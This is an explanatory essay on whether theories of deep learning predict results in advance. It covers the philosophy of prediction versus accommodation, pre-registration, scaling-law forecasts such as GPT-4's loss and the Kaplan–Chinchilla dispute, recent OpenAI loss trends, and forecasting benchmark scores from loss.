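# How well explanations of deep learning have predicted results in advance

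## What counts as a prediction made in advance

Deep learning is the method behind most of today's artificial intelligence, including the large language models that power chatbots. It involves training neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, on large collections of examples. Practitioners found most of their techniques by trial and error, and theory has tended to come later. Someone notices that networks do something odd, and over the next few years researchers propose several explanations. Some of those explanations may well be right, but researchers who already know a result can fit their explanation to it, so a good fit alone does not show that they have found the real cause.

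In a smaller body of work, researchers write down what a measurement will show before making it, basing the prediction on a curve, a theorem or an account of a network's inner workings. It matters to anyone who has to rely on an explanation of a neural network how often researchers have done this and how well the predictions have held, especially when the explanation is the reason for calling a system safe.

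### Training, and the kinds of explanation at issue

A network takes in numbers that encode an image or a stretch of text, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic and puts out more numbers, for instance a probability for every possible next word. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are its *weights*, and before training they are random. Training needs a score for how wrong the outputs are, the *loss*. For a language model the loss is the average error in predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). *Gradient descent* then lowers the loss in many small steps, each of the form

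θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, and ∇L for its gradient, the direction of change in the weights that makes the loss climb most steeply. The minus sign sends the weights downhill. The number η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. It is a *hyperparameter*, meaning that a person picks it before training starts.

A network has to do well on examples outside its training data, so researchers hold some examples back from training as *test data*. A network can reduce its training loss almost to zero by memorising the training examples, including their noise, and still do badly on the test data. This is called *overfitting*, and philosophers have criticised theories for the same failure.

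In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record every weight and gradient of a network in training, and that the difficulty lies in how complex the interactions between the parts are. Experiments are also unusually easy to repeat, which makes deep learning a good place to test predictions but also makes it easy for researchers to fool themselves. A team can run forty variants of a small experiment in an afternoon and write up the theory that fits the best result.

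Explanations of deep learning differ in what they could predict. A *fitted law* is a formula with a few constants that researchers adjust until it matches their measurements. The best-known are *scaling laws*, which relate a network's final loss to its size, its data or the computing power used to train it. They are usually power laws, in which the loss falls in proportion to some fixed power of the other quantity. Simon and colleagues compare them to Kepler's and Boyle's laws, which people discovered before deriving them from deeper principles. As of April 2026, they still could not explain why the loss follows power laws. To develop a *mathematical theory of training*, researchers start from the update rule above, simplify the network until they can solve the equations, for example by letting its layers grow infinitely wide, and derive what training will do. A *described mechanism* comes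 from studying the internal workings of a trained network. Researchers in this field, *mechanistic interpretability*, look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, and circuits, which are parts of the network that carry out an identifiable computation.

A scaling law predicts one number for a whole network without explaining it. A mechanism should give much more detailed predictions, such as what the network will do with a particular input or what will go wrong if someone removes a part. For both, whether a prediction succeeds is a separate question from how far it extends beyond the conditions already studied. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), deep learning has relatively few theories that extrapolate reliably to distant conditions, and theorists' predictions typically apply within closely related settings.

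### Why the order of theory and data might matter

Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century over whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting a result in advance than for *accommodation*, which means fitting an explanation to results already known. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and that it was strange for scientists to make much of them (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, 2018). Douglas and Magnus still found considerable disagreement when they surveyed the question much more recently in *State of the field*.

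In *Science and Pseudoscience*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos judged research programmes by whether they made novel predictions. He called a programme progressive if its theories lead to the discovery of new facts, and degenerating if its defenders devise theories only to fit facts they already have. One of his examples is Edmond Halley's use of Newton's mechanics to predict when a comet would return. It returned on schedule, after Newton and Halley had both died. Lakatos says Halley predicted the return to the minute, but Halley actually predicted the year. Rival accounts gave no reason to expect a return, and Kepler's theory ruled it out because it had comets moving in straight lines.

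Lakatos's argument depends more on how a theory contrasts with its rivals than on when the facts were discovered. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) defined a novel fact as one that the competing theory makes improbable or rules out, and he used "prediction" to include facts recorded before the theory existed.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober's *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004) makes an argument closer to everyday machine learning practice. Measurements contain noise, so a good theory should miss most of them by a little. Someone who builds a theory after seeing all the data may fit it to the noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts their example of two scientists. Penny Predictor proposes a theory from the first part of the data and then accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator waits for all the data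 and then proposes a theory that fits it. Penny's accurate predictions are evidence that she did not overfit, but an onlooker can't tell from Annie's good fit whether she overfit.

Hitchcock and Sober do not claim that Penny always has the advantage. If both theories are open to inspection, a statistician can compare them directly using the criterion Hirotugu Akaike derived in 1973, which subtracts the number of adjustable constants from the logarithm of the probability that a theory's best-fitting version gives to the data. A theory with many constants therefore has to fit much better to get the same score. Once both theories have been scored, their history adds no information. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it includes no guard against overfitting.

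Counting adjustable numbers is a poor guide to how a deep network will perform, because large networks can fit noisy training data exactly and still do well on new data. *What is overfitting* (2021) connects this puzzle to the debate over prediction and accommodation. But an explanation of a network is usually much smaller than the network, and the worry about overfitting still applies to it. A scaling curve has perhaps three constants, which are easy to count. Akaike's correction is not available for a verbal account of what a circuit does, because the account has no constants to count, even though its author may have revised it a dozen times. An onlooker then has little to judge it by except whether it predicted anything.

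### The reply that only logic counts

John Maynard Keynes thought the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some independent reason for it, and he thought this reason provides the support that others credit to the timing. Colin Howson added a counterexample, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An urn holds black and white tickets in unknown proportion. Someone draws a large number of them, putting each one back, and concludes that the fraction of black tickets in the urn is about the same as the fraction drawn. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was built from them.

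John Worrall's version of the reply is the most useful for deep learning. Worrall divides a theory into a core and some free parameters that the core leaves open. The wave theory of light, for example, does not settle the wavelength of sodium light. An experimenter can calculate the wavelength from the bright and dark fringes behind two slits, but those fringes support the completed theory only if something else already supports the wave theory. If the completed theory also gives the right result for a different experiment, with one slit, that success supports the core as well. For a scaling law, runs on small networks set the constants, as the sodium fringes set the wavelength, and the run on the large network is the new experiment. The parallel is not perfect, because thirty small runs that all lie on a three-constant curve already provide some evidence for the curve's shape, while three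 runs would provide none.

Worrall's *Prediction and accommodation revisited* denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first. The hardest case for this view is a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the apparently random results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another predicts all hundred before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would trust only the second person's prediction for the last toss, since the odds of guessing 99 tosses by luck are about one in 6 × 10²⁹, and some hidden method is far more likely. Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 results alternate between tails and heads. The person who only watched is then about as believable as the one who predicted. Lange argued that prediction seemed valuable in Maher's version because it was evidence that the results follow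 a pattern, which anyone can see in the altered version.

Worrall is probably right that the date of a prediction would add nothing for a reader who could see everything the theorists saw and tried. But readers of machine-learning papers seldom know how many networks the authors trained, which layers they looked at first, or how the hypothesis read in an earlier draft. The date of a prediction is indirect evidence about all of that. Philosophers call the view that dates matter only as indirect evidence *weak predictivism*, and few oppose it. Even critics of predictivism such as Robin Collins grant that knowing a theory predicted its data can reveal something about the theory.

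### How far a confirmed prediction should move belief

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a feel for the sizes involved. Suppose a reader gives some theory T a 20 per cent chance of being right and spreads the other 80 per cent over its rivals. The theory's authors predict that a larger network will reach a lower test loss than a smaller one. If T is right, this is 95 per cent likely. But almost everyone expects larger networks to do better, so on the rival views it is 90 per cent likely. The larger network does do better, and

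P(T | result) = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.19 / 0.91 ≈ 0.21.

The prediction came true, and belief in T has crept from 20 to 21 per cent.

Suppose instead that the authors had predicted a test loss between 2.30 and 2.34. T makes that 80 per cent likely. The rivals allow a wide range of values and give this narrow band only 4 per cent. The measurement lands inside it, and

P(T | result) = (0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.04) = 0.16 / 0.192 ≈ 0.83.

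The difference arises because the result was about 1.06 times as probable under T as under its rivals in the first case, and 20 times as probable in the second. The prediction was also risky, because a loss outside the band would have reduced belief in T to about 5 per cent.

This calculation doesn't use the date of the prediction, which fits Keynes and Worrall's view. But the date can affect what the reader should use in place of the 4 per cent, the chance of a match if T is wrong. Suppose the reader learns of the match only from the finished paper, and thinks there is an even chance that the authors would have adjusted the theory until it gave whatever loss they observed. The chance of a reported match is then 90 per cent if T is right (the average of 100 and 80) and 52 per cent if T is wrong (the average of 100 and 4). The probability that T is right becomes 0.18 / 0.596, or about 30 per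 cent. In this example, a trustworthy record that the prediction came first would raise it to 83 per cent.

### Grades of prediction

A *prospective prediction* is a statement of what a measurement will show, made before anyone has seen the result. The evidence that it was made beforehand varies considerably, and four grades of evidence cover the cases that arise in deep learning.

| Grade | What establishes the order | What a reader still takes on trust |
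|---|---|---|
| Publicly registered in advance | A dated record, open to outsiders, holds the prediction and the pass mark before anyone collects or reads the data | That the authors had not seen the outcome of very similar runs |
| Derived first and tested by the same authors in the same paper | The authors' own account | That the derivation did come first, and that predictions which failed are in the paper too |
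| Tested later by others | The publication date of the theory | That the testers chose a setting the theory covers |
| Fitted afterwards | Nothing, since the result came first | That the theory could not have fitted a different result equally well |

The rows are only a rough ranking. A test by an unconnected group years later often deserves more weight than one in the original paper, because the theorists can no longer adjust anything. A theory can also have several grades, one for each result.

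The top row requires *pre-registration*, which means recording predictions and pass-or-fail criteria, with a date, before collecting or reading the data. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends that AI research borrow the practice from other fields so that reviewers can tell predictions from hypotheses formed after seeing the results. It adds that pre-registration can make projects longer and more stressful, but that researchers who have tried it still recommend it.

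*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a language model keeps through its training, illustrates the work involved in recording predictions in advance. Its authors entered every threshold and directional prediction in version control, software that keeps a history of changes to a file, before the relevant data existed or anyone had read them. They froze the document, added later changes as dated amendments and released it all with their code. The published record includes failures. Of the seven applicable outcomes that the authors had named beforehand as refutations, two occurred. They marked some predictions unscoreable because the test was invalid, and did not count those as passes.

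*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) openly uses a weaker kind of record. The researchers predicted that a transition in the behaviour of groups of language models would fall at 0.435, give or take 0.03. They saved this prediction in a file with a timestamp and a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since the hash was made. But the researchers kept the record themselves instead of lodging it with a third party, so an outsider cannot be sure when they made the file or the hash. This kind of record therefore sits between the first two rows of the table. The paper also lists other predictions, which the researchers computed after the group experiments and had not registered.

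### Directions, new phenomena and numbers

Predictions also differ in how specific they are. The least specific give only whether a quantity will rise or fall, and random guessing would get about half of these right. Some predictions describe a phenomenon that nobody has yet looked for, such as *ungrokking*, in which a network that has learned to generalise loses that ability with further training. Others are numerical, such as OpenAI's forecast of the final loss of its language model GPT-4, based on much smaller models.

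Success rates can differ considerably depending on whether they include predictions that got the direction right but missed the threshold. *LawKAN* (2026), a paper on a new type of network layer, lists 130 predictions logged before the experiments were run. The results met the registered standard in 83 cases, went in the predicted direction but missed the threshold in 14, refuted the prediction in 29, and were inconclusive in 4. Counting the 14 as successes would raise the success rate from 64 to 75 per cent. Readers can calculate both rates because the log lists those cases separately. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which examines the internals of small language models, argues generally for setting numerical pass marks before the analysis, because a claim that misses its mark has then clearly failed and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker claim that the data happen to support.

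A numerical prediction is not always riskier than a qualitative one, however. If the results for the last five networks lie on a straight line and the theory puts the sixth on the same line, simply extending the line gives the same prediction, so a correct result is little evidence for the theory over extrapolation. A new phenomenon can be strong evidence even without a precise number, as long as the rival accounts gave no reason to expect it. In both cases, the method in the worked example requires the probability of the result under the rival accounts, which papers often leave out.

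### Falsifiability as part of the definition

Some researchers want to require explanations of a network's mechanisms to make testable predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that an explanation counts as mechanistic only if it meets four criteria. It must be *model-level*, meaning it concerns the network itself and not the software around it; *ontic*, meaning it refers to things that really exist inside the network; *causal-mechanistic*, meaning it traces an unbroken chain of steps from input to output; and *falsifiable*, which they take to mean that it yields testable predictions. They also want the explanation's intermediate steps to match what the network computes at each layer, which is a stricter requirement than matching its final answer.

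Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), describes the kind of problem that prompts such rules. Two teams studying the same algorithmic task produced seemingly valid explanations of the same network, but the mechanisms they proposed contradict each other. The paper therefore distinguishes how well an explanation fits the data its authors had from how well it does on data they had not seen, and compares the two to a network's scores on training and test data.

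*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model whose training examples include no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. One neuron becomes active whenever the model chooses a masculine word. It might be detecting doctors, which would make the model biased, or men, which would not. Both readings fit every training example, so only an input for which they predict different activity can decide between them. Lee and colleagues conclude that interpretability has to produce falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims before anyone can use it to evaluate a model, and they find that many current mechanistic interpretations fall short.

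However, an explanation can meet some of the four criteria without meeting the others. Varma and colleagues (2023) predicted ungrokking, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify their work as non-ontic because it relies on a hypothetical measure of how "efficient" a circuit is, which may not correspond to anything real inside the network. The work is therefore not a mechanistic explanation by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition.

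## Forecasting a model's loss from smaller models

A company can't afford to train one of the largest language models several times with different settings and keep the best, so its engineers experiment on much smaller networks and use the results to forecast how the full-size run will turn out. They usually forecast the loss on text held back from training.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how a model's loss is calculated. The model reads the first three words and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on "chocolate" is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50 per cent and 2.30 for 10 per cent. The average of these losses over all the tokens in a long text is the model's loss on that text, which some researchers call *log-perplexity*.

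### A power law with a floor

The formula that OpenAI used to forecast the loss of GPT-4 has three constants:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, falling by the same percentage with each doubling. The constant c is the *irreducible loss*, which more compute can't reduce. Even an ideal predictor would have some loss, because a writer can continue most sentences in more than one way.

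Some invented numbers show how an extrapolation works. A team trains three small models with 1, 100 and 10,000 units of compute and measures losses of 3.00, 2.20 and 1.80. The first hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.80 and the second lowered it by 0.40, half as much. On a curve of this form, every further hundredfold increase achieves half as much as the one before. The remaining falls of 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and so on add up to 0.40, which puts the floor at 1.40. The excess at one unit of compute was 1.60, so a = 1.60, and b = log 0.5 / log 100 ≈ −0.15. For a model with 10,000 times the compute of the largest of the three,

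L(10⁸) = 1.60 × (10⁸)^(−0.15) + 1.40 ≈ 0.10 + 1.40 = 1.50.

The floor makes a large difference to the forecast. A power law without one, drawn through the last two measurements, gives 1.20 for the same model. Small measurement errors also matter. If the third measurement had been 1.82 instead of 1.80, that difference of 0.02 would raise the forecast by 0.05, to 1.55. Real teams use more than three runs, which averages out some of the noise, but they still have to infer the floor from models whose loss is well above it.

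### The forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss that extrapolated equally far. OpenAI fitted the curve to smaller models, each trained by the same methods with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run started and used no partial results from that run. It measured loss on a collection of its own computer code that it had kept out of the training data. In the report's graph, GPT-4's final loss lies almost exactly on the extrapolated curve.

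Outsiders could confirm from the graph that one smooth curve passes close to all the points, but they could check little else. OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, training compute, data and training method, for reasons of competition and safety. The graph shows compute only relative to GPT-4's. Nobody outside the company could repeat the small runs or find out whether OpenAI had left some out or tried other curves first. In its report, OpenAI called the accuracy high but gave no figure for the error. It said it had registered a separate forecast of GPT-4's coding ability before training ended, but mentioned no such record for the loss, so the evidence that the loss forecast came first is OpenAI's own account.

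The report describes power laws as a good approximation for "properly-trained" language models. If GPT-4 had missed the curve, OpenAI could reasonably have blamed the training run and kept the law, so the run was a weaker test of the law. Engineers want a forecast that can reveal a faulty run, and the report gives increased confidence in the training as a reason for making one.

In *nanoLM* (2023), researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and elsewhere publicly tested the same formula, with C standing for the number of parameters (the network's weights) instead of compute. They trained a series of models with up to 3.4 billion parameters and predicted a loss of 2.861 for one with 52 billion. The actual loss was 2.883. In a second series, they predicted a loss of 3.381 for a model with 26 billion parameters and measured 3.41.

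Both forecasts were within 1 per cent of the actual loss, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the two largest models in each series had similar losses. In the first series, the next-largest model, with 3.4 billion parameters, had a loss of 2.958. The formula predicted that the largest model's loss would be 0.097 lower, and it was 0.075 lower. In the second series, the predicted fall was 0.069 and the actual fall was 0.04. Guessing that the largest model would do no better than the next largest would have given an error of less than 3 per cent in the first series and just over 1 per cent in the second. The formula beat that guess both times, but it also overestimated the benefit of size both times.

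### How to divide compute between parameters and data

Developers also use scaling laws to decide how to divide training compute between a larger network and more text, and an influential early law led them to divide it badly. Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with fixed compute, doubling N means halving D. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted a law for the best N at each compute budget, and developers relied on it when choosing the size of GPT-3 and several later models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published a law that gave very different values for the best N.

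In both laws, the best number of parameters is proportional to C^s, where C is compute, but the value of s differs. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) gives Kaplan's exponent as 0.88, or 0.73 after a correction that Kaplan's team applied, and Hoffmann's as 0.5. With a hundred times more compute, a developer using an exponent of 0.73 would train a network 29 times larger on 3.5 times more text. Both would grow tenfold if the exponent were 0.5.

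The formula that Hoffmann's team popularised shows where such an exponent comes from. It has a separate term for each kind of shortage:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, the second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little text. With compute fixed, raising N by a small percentage lowers D by about the same percentage. The split is best when a small shift either way would not reduce the loss, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Combining this with C = 6ND makes the best N proportional to C^s, where s = β/(α+β). If α and β are equal, s is 0.5, and parameters and text should grow at the same rate. Substituting the best split back into the formula makes the loss above E proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which is the simpler power law in compute.

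Hoffmann's team tested the new law by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Chinchilla outperformed larger models trained with similar amounts of compute. Kaplan's law implied that a model trained with that much compute should be much larger, so the result supported the new law over Kaplan's.

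Hoffmann's law also has critics, who point to wide margins of error and discrepancies between the team's three methods. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately distorted the parameter counts in four ways and refitted the law. Its main results held under sizeable distortions, although systematic errors could make the best ratio of text to parameters change with scale.

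### What went wrong with Kaplan's law

Hoffmann's team suspected that its result differed from Kaplan's because of learning-rate decay, which shrinks the steps of gradient descent towards the end of training. Kaplan's team had not adjusted the decay to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues tested this and other explanations in more than 900 training runs, with models of 16 sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text. They first reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed one thing at a time.

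| Setup | Exponent s, OpenWebText2 | Exponent s, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Final layer's compute included | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay fitted to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Batch size and other settings tuned for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The first correction adds the compute used by the last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for each token. Kaplan's team had left it out, which understated the compute by about 10 per cent in the larger models and about 90 per cent in the smallest. The second concerns *warmup*, an initial period in which the learning rate gradually rises. Kaplan's team used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for models of every size. The best training length for many small models was hardly longer than that, so getting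 past the warmup took more text than they should have needed.

Adding the decay, which Hoffmann's team had used to explain the gap, made little difference. Tuning closed the rest of the gap, especially tuning the *batch size*, the amount of text the network processes between adjustments of its weights. Kaplan's batches were so large that the best small models got only a few hundred adjustments. The last row uses no decay, so decay can't be essential to Hoffmann's law.

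All three causes distorted the results for small models more than those for large ones, which tilted the whole line. The line still fitted the data closely. When Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's law on RefinedWeb, it accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the best model sizes, and the margin of error on the exponent ran only from 0.82 to 0.85. Their corrected law fitted slightly less well, at 99.7 per cent, so anyone judging by fit alone would have had no reason to doubt the wrong law and might even have preferred it.

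### How much tuning a small model needs

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that tuning matters more than any other choice in fitting a scaling law. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models of up to 268 million. At each size they tried different combinations of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and kept the best results. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, they still could not estimate one reliably. With 64, the law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

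Good settings are much rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Trying four combinations at random gives about a 28 per cent chance of getting that close with the smaller model and about a 73 per cent chance with the larger one. Reaching 73 per cent with the smaller model takes 16 tries. A team that tries the same number of combinations at every size will therefore tend to underestimate how well its small models can perform, by an amount that varies with luck from size to size.

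How parameters were counted mattered less for forecasting the loss than the earlier dispute would suggest. Lourie and colleagues counted them in six different ways and got a reasonable law for the loss each time. Porian and colleagues had found that including the last layer in the count shifted the exponent for the best model size by more than 0.1. That exponent is a separate quantity from the loss, and a law that estimates the loss well can still give the wrong model size.

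A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor, so even many university groups can run a search over 256 combinations. But Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors. Their largest test model was only about eight times the size of the largest one they used for fitting. They recommend using small experiments mainly to learn which of two designs improves more with scale. To demonstrate this, they compared two positions for the *normalisation* layers, which keep a network's internal numbers within a workable range, and found that placing them before the other operations works better as models grow. Researchers had already reached that conclusion after years of experience with large models, so the result supports the method but is not a new prediction.

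### The fall in OpenAI's losses since early 2026

Three years after the GPT-4 report, OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet trained further to act as assistants, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The test text was again OpenAI's own code. According to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. This means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47.

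Most of that improvement was recent. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses by date in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The exact ratio should be treated with caution. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the held-out data set is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, though the post expresses doubt about this. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. If the new tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, which would hide some real progress in the early years and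 exaggerate the contrast with 2026. The change in tokens could not by itself produce a sudden fall two years later.

Such a fall could be consistent with the power law, because METR's lines relate the loss to the date, not to compute. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, the formula gives ever smaller improvements, like the 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20 of the invented example, whereas OpenAI's improvements got larger. But a large enough jump in spending on compute would speed up the fall in loss without any departure from the curve. OpenAI did not publish the compute behind each model, and Raschka would have liked to see the same graph with compute on the horizontal axis.

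How much more compute is needed depends on the floor, which nobody knows. If the floor for this text were 0.60, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove nearly half of the excess loss and, with the invented exponent of −0.15, take about 80 times as much compute. If the floor were 0.20, the same drop would remove only about a fifth of the excess and take about 5 times as much compute.

A more basic reason the record can't refute the law is that the constants a and b belong to a particular recipe (the architecture, training data and training procedure). A different recipe has a different curve. Porian and colleagues note that the loss in such a formula would ideally be the one that the best possible design and training method achieve, but in practice researchers measure a single configuration at each size. OpenAI fitted its 2023 forecast to models it had trained by the same methods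 as GPT-4, so the forecast had no bearing on what would happen once the methods improved.

Training methods for language models have improved steadily. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated from more than 200 evaluations that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, retrained small models with the public recipes and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient overall, which is equivalent to halving the compute needed every 13 months.

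A developer can fit a new curve to each new recipe, but only after inventing the recipe, and small runs may still undervalue it. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses improvements that have little effect on small models, or even harm them, but help more as compute grows. In one of Davidson's invented examples, a design uses about 10 per cent less compute in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Someone who tested the design only on the small model might well discard it.

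Because the law depends on the recipe, a missed forecast doesn't refute it if the recipe changed. But a defender could then blame every missed forecast on some change in the recipe, which is the kind of rescue that Lakatos thought characteristic of a degenerating research programme. The law stays testable only if the forecaster specifies the recipe beforehand and someone can check that the developer kept to it, which only OpenAI could do for GPT-4.

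### Delayed research or a faster pace

The figures alone don't show why the loss began to fall faster. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a rush of advances in AI research as early as 2027, comparable to the recent one in mathematics, and a reader might see its first signs in the 2026 figures. gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and Greg Brockman, one of its founders, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated ideas and then used computing power it could not exploit before. gw calls this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat" but does not claim to know that it is correct.

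The timing fits, since Spud appeared just after the point where METR's two lines meet. The earlier record also fits, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little despite being almost three years apart. However, gw proposed the explanation after seeing the graph, and the main facts behind it were already public, so this match is an accommodation.

The two readings lead to different predictions. If gw is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly again, because a backlog runs out. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. A model would get from 0.76 to the middle of that range in a little over five months at METR's recent rate, or in about three years at the old one. Later models will show which is closer, although a slowdown could have other causes and a single model that arrived early would be weak evidence.

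### Whether a fitted curve explains anything

For some purposes, it hardly matters why the loss curve has its shape. An engineer whose new model departs from the curve has learned something useful even without an explanation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 law, is now chief science officer at Anthropic, another AI developer.

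But an explanation should also cover what happens when conditions change, and the curve does very little of this. Kaplan's 2020 law was a poor guide for developers because its exponent partly reflected warmup length and batch size, neither of which appears in the formula. Porian and colleagues did explain why two teams had measured different exponents, by identifying causes, changing them one at a time and observing how the exponent changed. They knew beforehand that their target was 0.5, so they were partly fitting a known result. Still, they tuned their settings only on RefinedWeb, and the same settings gave 0.518 on the other dataset, with a margin of error that included 0.5.

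Simon and colleagues' comparison of scaling laws with Kepler's laws is apt, and it shows a weakness, which is that scaling laws don't explain their own constants. Kepler's third law relates the time a planet takes to orbit the Sun to the size of its orbit. Jupiter's moons obey the same law with a different constant, and Kepler's work doesn't explain the difference. Newton's theory does, because it shows that the constant depends on the mass of the central body. Scaling laws likewise keep their form from one recipe to the next while their constants change, and researchers have to measure the constants again each time. Some researchers have tried to derive the exponent from the statistics of text. A theory that did this would begin to fill the gap, because it would give at least one of the constants before anyone had trained a network.

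## Forecasting abilities from loss

Developers usually care more about what a model can do, such as writing working programs or solving school mathematics problems, than about its loss. Researchers call tests of these abilities *downstream tasks*. OpenAI forecast both GPT-4's loss and its performance on one downstream task. Several groups have since tried to make forecasts of downstream performance routine, with much more mixed results than for loss.

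### From compute to loss, and from loss to score

A typical forecast has two steps. Researchers use small models to predict the loss of a large one, and then convert the predicted loss into a test score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, did this for eight multiple-choice tests. They measured each model's loss on the correct answers to the test questions, and predicted it from parameters and tokens with the formula that Hoffmann's team popularised. To get from loss to score they fitted an S-shaped curve:

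accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L is the loss on the correct answers, and a, b, k and L₀ are constants. When the loss is high, accuracy is close to b, the level expected from guessing. As the loss falls, accuracy climbs fastest around L₀ and then levels off near a + b.

The "ladder" in the title is a set of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four lengths of training for each size. Bhagia and colleagues used them to forecast the scores of two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The ladder took 1 per cent of the compute used for the two larger models. On four of the eight tests, the forecasts for both models were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores, and the average error over all eight was about 4 points.

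Either step can go wrong. On CommonsenseQA, the forecast of the 7-billion-parameter model's loss was off by 12 per cent, but the final forecast of its accuracy was off by only 4 per cent. On OpenBookQA, the loss forecast was within about 1 per cent, but the accuracy forecast was off by 11 per cent. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, and its scores fluctuate a lot from one point in training to the next.

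The same error in forecast loss can cause a large or small error in the predicted score, depending on where it falls on the S-curve. Take a hypothetical test on which guessing scores 25 per cent and a perfect model scores 100, with L₀ = 0.8 and k = 10. If the true loss is 0.80 and the forecast is 0.84, the predicted score is about 7 points too low. If the true loss is 0.40 and the forecast is 0.44, it is less than 1 point too low. Forecasts are therefore least reliable while an ability is developing, when developers would most want them.

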